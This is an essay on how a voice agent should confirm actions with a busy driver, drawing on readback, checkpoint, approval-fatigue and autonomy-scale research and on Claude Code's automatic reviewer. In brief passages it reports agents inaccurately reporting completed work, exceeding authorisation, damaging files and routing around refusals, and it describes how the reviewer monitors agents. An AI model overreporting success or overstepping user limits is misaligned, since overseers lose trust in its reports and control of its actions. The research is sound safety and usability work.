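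Needless questions can also create errors. In an example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a system correctly transcribed "There something like that" but asked the speaker to repeat it. The speaker said "There's something like that", and the system replaced the correct words with the new ones. This mistake is harmless, but every unnecessary question risks making the agent replace something it had right.

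The agent may also hear "yes" correctly when the driver is thinking of something else. Suppose it holds back a question about a hotel booking during ten minutes of heavy traffic, then asks, "Shall I cancel it?" The driver, who has been worrying about work, thinks "it" means the three o'clock meeting and says yes. A recording would sound like clear approval to cancel the hotel. An agent that defers its questions should therefore state the full action every time it asks, such as "cancel the hotel booking", even if it has done so before.

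### Readback between pilots and controllers

Pilots and air traffic controllers have long confirmed instructions by voice. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. In a car, the agent would repeat the driver's instruction, and the driver would listen for mistakes.

*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) summarises studies of how well readback works in air traffic control. Research on control towers in the 1990s found mistakes in at most 1 per cent of readbacks, and controllers left 40 per cent of those mistakes uncorrected. A later study of radar approach control found mistakes in 6 per cent, with 92 per cent uncorrected, although the difference may come from the method of analysis.

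Controllers failed to correct at least two in five readback mistakes, even though listening to readbacks is part of their job. Some may have noticed a mistake and let it pass because it didn't matter. Drivers know their own plans better than a controller knows each pilot's, but they are also busy driving. The catch rate of one half in the earlier hotel example was invented, but the controllers' record suggests that it was not too pessimistic.

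Readback errors also became more frequent as instructions grew more complex, according to studies from the 1990s that Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) summarise. This is a reason to keep spoken confirmations short. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a controller at New York's JFK airport told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot's readback omitted the turn. The controller did not object, perhaps because there was no other sensible way to go. An agent can likewise leave out details that have only one plausible option. It doesn't have to mention that the message will go by text, but it should say which Dana will get it.

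Readback shows that a pilot has heard an instruction, but not that the pilot will follow it. This limitation matters more for agents than for pilots. An agent could correctly repeat "cancel the hotel if it's free" and then misread the cancellation terms. It should read out its conclusion ("cancelling is free"), because that is where the mistake is likely to be.

### Confirmation as a scheduling problem

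Moving a meeting or cancelling a room may take an agent a dozen steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied at which steps the agent should stop for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end.

When the result was wrong, people usually went through the same cycle. They compared the result with what they wanted, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent what to change, and waited while it redid the rest. The most common mistake was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case its list of actions included "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July. A voice assistant that composed its confirmation from such a list would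 read out the wrong date, so it should take the details from the booking page.

The researchers turned the cycle into a formula for the user's expected time from the last check to the end of the task:

expected time = confirm + *P*(no error) × remaining time + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × (diagnose + correct + redo + remaining time)

The sum covers every step since the last check. The remaining time depends on where the later checks come, so an algorithm starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next check for each starting point.

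A rough calculation shows how much time an extra check saves. In one shopping task, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each and got each one right 87.5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴ = 41 per cent. A check after step four catches such a mistake before the agent takes the remaining four steps, which saves 80 seconds. On average the check saves 0.41 × 80 = 33 seconds, enough to justify a short look from the user. If the agent got 99 per cent of steps right, the check would save only about 3 seconds.

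Forty-eight people then tried both approaches on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The agent was simulated, with a mistake built into six of each person's seven trials. Tasks took 13.54 per cent less time on average with checks along the way (228.86 seconds) than with a single check at the end (264.70 seconds). Thirty-nine of the 48 people (81 per cent) preferred the checks along the way.

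Most of the time saved was on tasks where the mistake came early, which people finished about 29 per cent sooner. When the mistake came in the middle, they finished about 2 per cent sooner, and when it came late, the extra checks made the task take 4.5 per cent longer.

These results don't carry over well to a driver. The participants had nothing else to do and could look at screenshots. More importantly, 78 per cent of the total time was the agent's own working time. Intermediate checks saved time on diagnosis and redoing work, but people spent more time on confirmations, which is worthwhile at a desk. A driver will be on the road anyway, so it hardly matters whether the agent takes four minutes or five, but each extra question requires the driver's attention. Minimising total time would therefore give the driver too many checks.

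The model also assumes that users spot every mistake at a check and that the agent can redo any step. In the preliminary study, people missed a mistake in 5 of 40 trials, even at a desk. An agent can replace an item in a shopping cart, but it can't unsend an email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. For the hotel, that check belongs just before the agent cancels. Checking early still makes sense when later steps depend on the answer. If the driver has two bookings, the agent should ask which one the driver means before it reads the terms of either.

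### Morae and choices the user cannot see

Blind people cannot glance at a website to see what an agent is doing there. For *Morae* (2025), Peng, Li and colleagues gave four blind or low-vision people an agent for a week and collected their requests. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but it had done only 189 of them correctly. It had failed at 113, and in the other 182 it had filled in something the user had not specified or picked one of several options that fitted the request.

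One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning the others. In interviews about selected tasks, participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95 per cent of such cases. A confirmation such as "Add the cheapest sparkling water?" would not have helped, because the user would have said yes without learning about the other flavours.

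The team then built Morae, an agent that looks for these choices. At each step it generates and answers questions about the request, such as whether several items on the page fit. If it finds no real ambiguity, it carries on. If it finds one, it pauses and asks the user, after looking for more detail if it doesn't have enough to explain the ambiguity. During a pause it shows labelled buttons and text fields that a screen reader can announce. It plays different sounds for clicks, typing and requests for input.

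Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's agent Operator and with TaxyAI, the simpler agent that Morae extends.

| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, average | 5.50 | 3.90 | 2.60 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences, average | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Time spent | 129 s | 87 s | 56 s |

All ten preferred Morae, although it was the slowest. In a separate test on 256 tasks, Morae succeeded more often than Operator when there was a choice to make (65.6 per cent against 50.8) but less often when there was none (44.8 against 55.5). It paused about 70 per cent of the times it should have, and about 40 per cent of its pauses were unnecessary or too early.

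A blind person at a desk can put up with a needless pause, and may even welcome it as a sign of what the agent is doing, but for a driver, four needless questions in ten are a serious problem. Morae's buttons also don't translate into speech, because the driver would have to remember several spoken options to compare them. Participants in the study gave the agent their full attention for up to two hours, and nobody has shown that Morae still helps when the user is also watching traffic.

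But drivers share the underlying problem, because they can't see the alternatives either. An agent can mention a choice without reading out a list: "Thursday at four thirty suits everyone, and so does Wednesday at ten" takes about five seconds to say. It should do this only for choices the driver would care about, which probably include the day of a meeting but not the lane of a car park. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring how necessary each pause is, so that the agent stops more readily for a payment than for scrolling. For a driver, the threshold would have to be higher for every kind of pause.

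### Wording for the driver's three requests

An agent should ask about separate actions in separate questions. "Shall I text Dana, move your meeting and cancel the hotel?" requires three decisions, and if the driver says "yes, but keep the hotel if there's a fee", the agent has to work out which parts the "yes" covers. The advice to confirm related items together applies to the details of one action, such as a date and a price.

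Each question should state early the details that could cause harm: who is affected, what will happen, how much it costs and which part the driver cannot undo. These drafts follow that rule, and their times assume 150 words a minute.

| Action | Spoken wording | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Message to Dana | "Telling Dana Whitlock you'll be twenty minutes late." | 3 s |
| Meeting | "Six people will get a notice. Move your three o'clock to Thursday at four thirty?" | 6 s |
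| Hotel, free to cancel | "Harbour Hotel, tonight: cancelling is free but final. Give up the room, or keep it?" | 6 s |
| Hotel, small fee | "Harbour Hotel, tonight: cancelling costs five euros. Give up the room, or keep it?" | 5–6 s |

Implicit confirmation is enough for a message to Dana, provided the agent pauses before sending it. The surname is the most useful word in the spoken confirmation because it lets the driver stop a message to the wrong Dana.

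The agent should ask explicitly about the meeting because six other people will act on the result. Leaving the number of people out of the question would save two seconds, but a driver who thought the calendar entry was private would approve something different from what the agent was about to do.

The hotel question uses the answers "keep it" and "give up the room", which are hard to confuse and which a passenger is unlikely to say by chance. It avoids "yes" and "no". It also avoids "cancel", because a driver who says it may mean the hotel booking or may want the assistant to drop the subject. If the agent hears anything else, or nothing, it should keep the room.

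These drafts apply findings about telephone enquiries and desk work to a moving car, so designers would have to test them there. Those tests should check whether choosing between two phrases takes more effort than saying "yes". If it does, the longer answer is worth requiring only for actions such as the hotel booking.

### Undo instead of asking

For many actions, undo is better than confirmation because it takes the user's attention only when something has gone wrong, rather than every time. If the agent moves a gym session on the driver's private calendar to the wrong day, the driver can move it back that evening without anyone else knowing.

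By contrast, *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus* describes Clark's view that people talking to each other prefer preventing a problem to warning of it, and warning of it to repairing it, because an extra turn takes little effort compared with a repair. That argument depends on repairs taking a lot of effort, so it doesn't apply when the user can undo everything with one word. Repairing an occasional mistake is then easier than answering a question each time to prevent it.

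But many actions can't really be undone, for example once Dana has read the message or someone else has taken the room. A hotel may also refuse to refund a fee. Disclosure is the worst case, because once the Echo had sent the private conversation to a contact, deleting the file could not make the conversation private again.

Undo also requires the user to notice the mistake in time. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent should announce its result and ask the user to accept or undo it, for example after adding page numbers to a document. That works when the user can inspect the document. The user who got the wrong sparkling water had no reason to say "undo", and a driver who hears "hotel cancelled" wouldn't suspect that the agent had cancelled next week's hotel by mistake.

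On the other hand, a driver who checks a calendar after parking will probably catch more mistakes than one who answers a question at 110 kilometres per hour, particularly if frequent confirmations have led the driver to answer without listening. An agent can therefore do the reversible part of an action immediately and leave the rest until the driver can check it. For example, it could move the meeting in the driver's own calendar now and notify the six colleagues only after the driver has parked and looked at the new time. This only works if the driver parks well before three o'clock. Otherwise the colleagues may arrive for the meeting before they hear that it has moved, so the agent has to ask while the driver is still on the road.

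## Why people approve without checking

Even people sitting at a screen with nothing else to watch often approve an agent's actions without reading them. If users answer "yes" to every question, the catch rate *q* is zero, and each question takes up attention without stopping any mistakes.

### How safe prompts teach people to say yes

Habituation is the fading of a response to a signal that keeps arriving without consequences. People who live beside a railway, for example, stop hearing the trains. When users accept confirmation prompts and nothing bad happens, after a few dozen they start accepting by reflex as soon as they see a prompt, regardless of its content. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue, although it can happen to users who don't feel tired.

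Reading every prompt is also a poor use of time. Suppose one prompt in 500 is harmful and each takes eight seconds to read. A careful user spends 4,000 seconds, more than an hour, for each harmful action found. A user who approves without reading saves that hour and gets the same result 499 times out of 500. They may not discover the one mistake until days later, when they no longer connect it with the click, so it does little to break the habit.

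Some prompts also don't contain enough information to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

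A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses only that one still approves 99.8 per cent. To measure what share of harmful prompts users refuse, researchers have to know which prompts were harmful.

### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Chrome and Firefox to study more than 25 million security warnings that people saw during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often they continued to the site despite the warning.

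| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always correct, and most people heeded them. Identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site had been set up badly, and people ignored them far more often. This is consistent with habituation, in which people learn to dismiss a warning that is usually false.

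Chrome also repeated the identity warning at every visit, while Firefox could remember that the user had accepted a site. The repetition may have made Chrome's users more habituated, but it also raises the share of warnings counted as ignored. Someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times has ignored nine warnings out of ten in Chrome, but only one out of two in Firefox if it remembers the accepted site.

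In Chrome, people ignored the most common identity error 81.8 per cent of the time and a rarer one, an expired certificate, 57.4 per cent of the time. They also clicked through the common error faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but also suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work.

Extra clicks did little to change people's minds. Firefox required three clicks to get past an identity warning, yet 85 per cent of the people who reached the last step completed it. The researchers suggest that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps. If the same holds for speech, an agent that asks "Give up the room?" and then "Are you sure?" will usually get the same answer to both questions.

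### The August 2026 study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on how people approve an agent's actions. Users of this coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, each of which covers a single action such as running a command. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work.

The same people evidently can say no to a plan, which comes up less often than a permission prompt, is written in ordinary language and describes the result the user wants. But the rejection rates for plans and prompts don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different approach. Anthropic also acknowledges that many of the approved commands were probably harmless.

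To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command could not run even if the tester approved it.

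Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Readers can use the published counts to calculate how often the testers and the reviewer agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
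| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Having people check everything the reviewer let through would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who clicks through prompts adds almost no protection against this kind of danger beyond what the reviewer provides.

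The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain this fall, but Anthropic does not say how it was decided when the dangerous command would appear. If the timing depended on how fast people worked, the testers who saw the command late may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Habituation within the session also cannot explain why five in six testers approved the command early on. They may already have had the habit of approving prompts, or had little reason to care.

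The testers had no stake in the code, and nothing they approved could damage their own work. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46 per cent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the automatic reviewer.

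Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Forty-eight per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 77 per cent said they look more closely when a request would change or delete something or grant extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people who skim may underestimate how much they miss.

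### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer.

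This comparison involves real work and real stakes, but users chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does so. If many users follow this practice, sessions with manual approval contain more opportunities for serious harm, whoever reviews them. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

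Other researchers should repeat the study, because Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that made it the default. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than having people constantly approve commands, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands. The experiment with testers is the stronger evidence because the testers and the automatic reviewer judged the same commands. It supports the claim that automatic review is better than habitual clicking, but it did not test someone carefully reading one important question.

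### How the automatic reviewer works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer skips file reads because they change nothing, and skips edits inside the current project because the user can inspect them afterwards. It checks actions that could do more harm, such as running system commands or sending data to an outside service.

The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent.

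When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the system ends the task instead.

This fallback would work badly for a driver. Three blocks in a row suggest that the agent has misunderstood the job or that the job is risky, so the driver would have to sort out a difficult problem in traffic. It is safer for the agent to stop and leave a message for later, provided nothing is due before the driver parks.

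The automatic reviewer became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. A later release extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on individual and team plans. Automatic review is moving beyond programming, but Anthropic's published measurements come from Claude Code.

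### From the desk to the driver's seat

A driver differs from the testers in several ways that affect the catch rate. The driver gets far fewer prompts. At three questions per drive, a driver would need 17 drives to reach 50 prompts, after which the testers caught only 5 per cent. Habituation might be slower with gaps between drives, but none of these studies followed people from day to day. The driver also has a personal stake in the result and knows more about a hotel booking than many users know about a system command.

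In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the job and 7 went beyond it.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions but 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Approval ranged from 21 per cent for announcing publicly that the user was travelling to 88 per cent for calling the airport to confirm the flight. These people were clearly reading the prompts, since they spent about eight seconds on each and refused unrequested actions much more often than the testers refused dangerous commands.

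The 60 per cent refusal rate only approximates how often people caught mistakes, because some may have wanted an extra action they hadn't asked for, such as buying travel insurance for twelve dollars. But in another group, participants approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

In a further group of 44 people, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and asked the user about the remaining ten actions, including all seven unrequested ones. The prompts described each action neutrally and did not recommend an answer. People still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly more than when they had to answer all 18 prompts. Reducing the number of questions therefore doesn't by itself make people answer the rest more carefully.

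Yan's participants had no real money at stake, but they could read each prompt and had nothing else to do. A driver has to follow a spoken question while watching the road, so a catch rate of 60 per cent is probably optimistic. The value of a question depends heavily on that rate. The earlier hotel example assumed that one booking in fifty goes wrong, at a cost of 200 euros.

| Catch rate, *q* | Where the figure comes from | Average saving from asking |
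|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yan's participants, refusing unrequested everyday actions | €2.40 |
| 13.6% | Testers, all sessions | €0.54 |
| 5% | Testers, after 50 or more prompts | €0.20 |

The table shows how far catch rates fall when a designer teaches users to say "yes" without checking, though none of these rates comes from drivers. Each unnecessary question about a calendar entry makes the later question about the hotel less useful.

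Time pressure may have a similar effect. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they would read nothing and simply test the result if they had three hours left to deliver a piece of work. A driver approaching a junction has only seconds to check an agent's request, and must attend to the road first.

The mistakes are also different. The planted commands looked dangerous to anyone who read them, but a request to cancel next week's hotel instead of tonight's sounds normal. Careful wording can make sure the driver hears the date, but the driver still has to check it against the right trip.

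### What an automatic reviewer cannot know

An automatic reviewer uses none of the driver's attention, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But many of the driver's decisions depend on what the driver wants, not on whether an action is dangerous. Sending a message to Dana is generally harmless, for example, but the driver may not want it sent.

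Anthropic found this limit in its own tests, where the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Independent researchers, whose work Yan summarises, also found that automated permission systems let some unauthorised actions through when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

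In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name. The reviewer is designed to block this because the user never said which job. A reviewer can detect that a request is ambiguous, but only the user can clarify it, as with a driver who has two hotel bookings.

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The company removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, including both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions made the reviewer worse at catching unauthorised actions. In the hotel example, a reviewer built this way would see the instruction "cancel the hotel if it's free" and the attempt to cancel, but not the page with the cancellation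 terms, so it couldn't tell whether cancelling was free. A booking assistant would need a separate check of the terms, for example one that reads the fee directly from the hotel's system.

Users also differ in what they want an agent to ask about. In an evaluation of the coding assistant *Hedwig* (2026), an AI model judged the same 11 programming operations for two simulated users whose preferences were written in advance. Four of the operations required a question first for the cautious user, and none did for the permissive user. The example is artificial, but it shows why a single rule can't suit both. For each of those four operations, a reviewer that doesn't know the user's preferences will either ask the permissive user an unnecessary question or skip one that the cautious user wanted.

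Some experienced users deal with this by keeping messages to other people out of automatic approval. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who uses automatic review in every session but has set it not to approve emails or chat messages. He doesn't want the agent to "act on my behalf when I'm communicating with another person". An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, also relies on automatic review but switches to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they don't show how common the practice is.

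Even a refusal can be hard to interpret. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits they had set. A driver who says "no" to texting Dana may object to the wording, to sending a text, or to telling Dana at all. If the agent sends an email instead, it has followed the driver's wishes in the first two cases but not the third. An automatic reviewer given only the "no" and the new email would also struggle to tell which the driver meant.

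Because of habituation, software can't reliably learn a user's preferences from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or time pressure, and that designers should not treat it as a lasting preference. A driver may say "yes" to forty messages in a row mainly to quiet the assistant. If the assistant learned from those answers, it would start sending messages without asking, even though the driver had never decided to allow that.

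## How much an assistant should do without asking

A driver's past answers are a poor guide to what they will allow, so someone has to decide deliberately what an agent may do without asking. The options range from only making suggestions to acting without telling the driver. Engineers have been naming the levels in between since the 1970s.

### Scales of autonomy

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to a chapter in a later O'Reilly book, they proposed levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

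SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, describes a scale of automation with ten levels. At level one, the computer offers no help. At levels two to four, it suggests several ways to do the task, ranks them, or recommends one. At level five, it carries out its recommendation if the human approves. At level six, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level seven, it acts and always informs the human afterwards, and at level eight, it informs the human only if asked. At level ten, the computer makes every decision itself.

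Critics complained that the scale does not help designers choose a level, but according to the O'Reilly chapter it was never meant to. A single number also describes a task like the hotel cancellation poorly, because the agent may do some parts alone and leave others to the driver. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level. For the hotel, these are finding the booking, working out what the terms mean, deciding whether to cancel, and making the cancellation.

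An agent could do the first two on its own and leave the decision to the driver. However, Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A driver who hasn't read the terms still makes the decision, but knows less of what they need to make it well.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after the role of the user:

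- An operator directs all the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may have no way to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
- An observer can read a log of what the agent does and can switch it off, but has no other control.

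Autonomy can be treated as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can still stop to ask before every action, and a simple one that only does calculations can run unattended all day. Better models make fewer mistakes, which is a reason to let them do more alone, but someone still has to decide how much.

Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Testers first run the agent without any help, then add help from a user round by round until it completes enough of its tasks. Its level depends on the least help it needs to reach that point. However, the helper in such a test is ready to respond. An agent that passes with a few quick approvals from an attentive tester might do much worse with the same number from someone driving on a motorway.

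*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a newer scale, with levels from A0 to A4. Zepf and colleagues' scale for functions in cars runs from 0 to 4. The table compares the parts of the four scales that concern who starts an action.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Zepf and colleagues | *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* |
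|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only suggests | 2–4 | Roughly 1 | 1 | A1 |
| Agent acts after approval | 5 | 4, for consequential actions | 2 | A2 |
| Agent acts unless the user objects | 6 | None | 3 | None |
| Agent acts by itself | 7–10 | 5 | 4 | A3 and A4, within limits |

An autonomy level is useless without the name of its scale. Depending on the scale, an agent "at level 3" may rank options, consult its user or act unless the user objects. Scales can also use the same term for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes one in which the AI is the human's consultant, whereas Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human's role.

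*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. An assistant that texts Dana, moves a meeting and cancels a hotel needs a level for each action, though one level for the whole agent may work for software with a single job.

### Act, ask or wait

In 1999 Horvitz described a way to choose between acting and asking. His program LookOut read the email that a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment partly filled in.

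*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Horvitz, describes a program that compares the value of acting with the value of not acting, both when the user wants the action and when the user doesn't. Acting is the better choice when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold. If the program can also ask, there are two thresholds. It should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

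The same reasoning extends the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking, with *p* the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss, *q* the catch rate and *c* the attention cost. Let *B* be the benefit of an action the user does want, and count doing nothing as zero. Then

value of acting = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

value of asking = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* − *c*

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *p* × *q* × *L* − *c*, so asking is better than acting only when *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, as before.

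In this example, there is a 5 per cent chance that the driver does not want the action (*p* = 0.05). A wanted action adds 10 units, an unwanted one subtracts 100, and a question subtracts 1. The table assumes that an inattentive driver catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes, which is the share of planted commands that professional testers refused. The last row assumes that after parking the driver catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and that answering subtracts 0.2 units and the delay subtracts 0.5.

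| Choice | Catch rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | | 9.5 − 5 | 4.5 |
| Ask an attentive driver | 100% | 9.5 − 0 − 1 | 8.5 |
| Ask an inattentive driver | 13.6% | 9.5 − 4.32 − 1 | 4.2 |
| Wait, then ask | 80% | 9.5 − 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 | 7.8 |

Asking an attentive driver nearly doubles the value of the action, but asking an inattentive one is slightly worse than not asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the driver catches at least 20 per cent of mistakes. It is better than waiting only if the driver catches more than 86 per cent, which is a lot to expect of someone in traffic.

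Horvitz's two thresholds also nearly meet when the driver is inattentive. With an attentive driver, asking is the best of the three immediate choices whenever the chance that the driver wants the action is between 10 and 99 per cent. With a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, that range shrinks to 90.7 to 92.6 per cent, and the agent should act above it and do nothing below it. An agent that can't get an attentive answer should therefore rarely ask, even when it is quite unsure.

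These numbers are illustrative, and the formulas assume that people never refuse an action they want. In Yan's experiment, people who had to answer every prompt refused 6 per cent of the necessary actions. A similar rate here would lower the value of asking, whether now or later, by about 0.6, but would not change the ranking of the four choices.

The estimate of *p* matters more. If the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent instead of 5, acting without asking is worth −1 instead of 4.5, but waiting is still worth 6.3. An agent that overestimates its accuracy therefore does far more damage if it acts without asking than if it waits. Long jobs make such overestimates likely, because each step adds a chance of error. If an agent needs 12 steps to cancel a room and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent.

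Horvitz notes that the thresholds also shift with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the agent should be surer before it acts. Failing to do something useful does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the agent can be less sure. Both effects apply to a driver who is late for a meeting, and which is larger depends on the action. A wrong text to Dana is a small disturbance, but learning that the hotel room is gone gives the driver a new problem to solve in heavy traffic.

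LookOut let users set the two thresholds. It could also do part of the job when it was unsure. If it couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz's principle is that doing less, but correctly, can save users from having to undo a bad guess. For the hotel, an agent could find the booking, check the deadline and have the cancellation page ready for the driver's next stop.

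### When the driver says nothing

An assistant that says "Shall I cancel the Harbour Hotel?" is asking for approval. One that says "I'll cancel the Harbour Hotel in thirty seconds unless you stop me" is giving the user a veto window, a period in which the user can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. The two are adjacent on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but a driver who doesn't answer keeps the room under approval and loses it under a veto window.

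Occupied users are often silent. A driver may be merging, may still be thinking, or may not have heard the announcement over the radio, or the phone may have lost its connection. If the agent has proposed cancelling a booking, silence leaves the booking in place under an approval rule but lets the agent cancel it under a veto rule. Under a veto rule, the agent also goes ahead when a broken microphone prevents the driver from objecting.

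The calculation above can show when this matters. Suppose the driver responds to only a share *r* of announcements, whether or not the action is a mistake, and that listening costs the same either way. Then

value of approval = *r* × [(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*] − *c*

value of a veto window = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *r* × *q*) × *L* − *c*

and the difference between them simplifies to

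veto − approval = (1 − *r*) × [(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*]

The term in square brackets is the value of acting without asking. A veto window is therefore better than approval only when it would be better for the agent to take the action unannounced than not to take it. The choice between a veto window and approval matters more when the driver is silent more often.

For example, let the driver respond half the time and catch every mistake when responding, with the other numbers as before.

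| Loss if the action is wrong | Value of approval | Value of a veto window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 500 | 3.75 | −4 |

Requiring approval blocks too many useful actions while the driver is silent if each mistake causes only the smaller loss. With the larger loss, the mistakes the assistant makes by acting during silence do more harm than all its useful actions do good.

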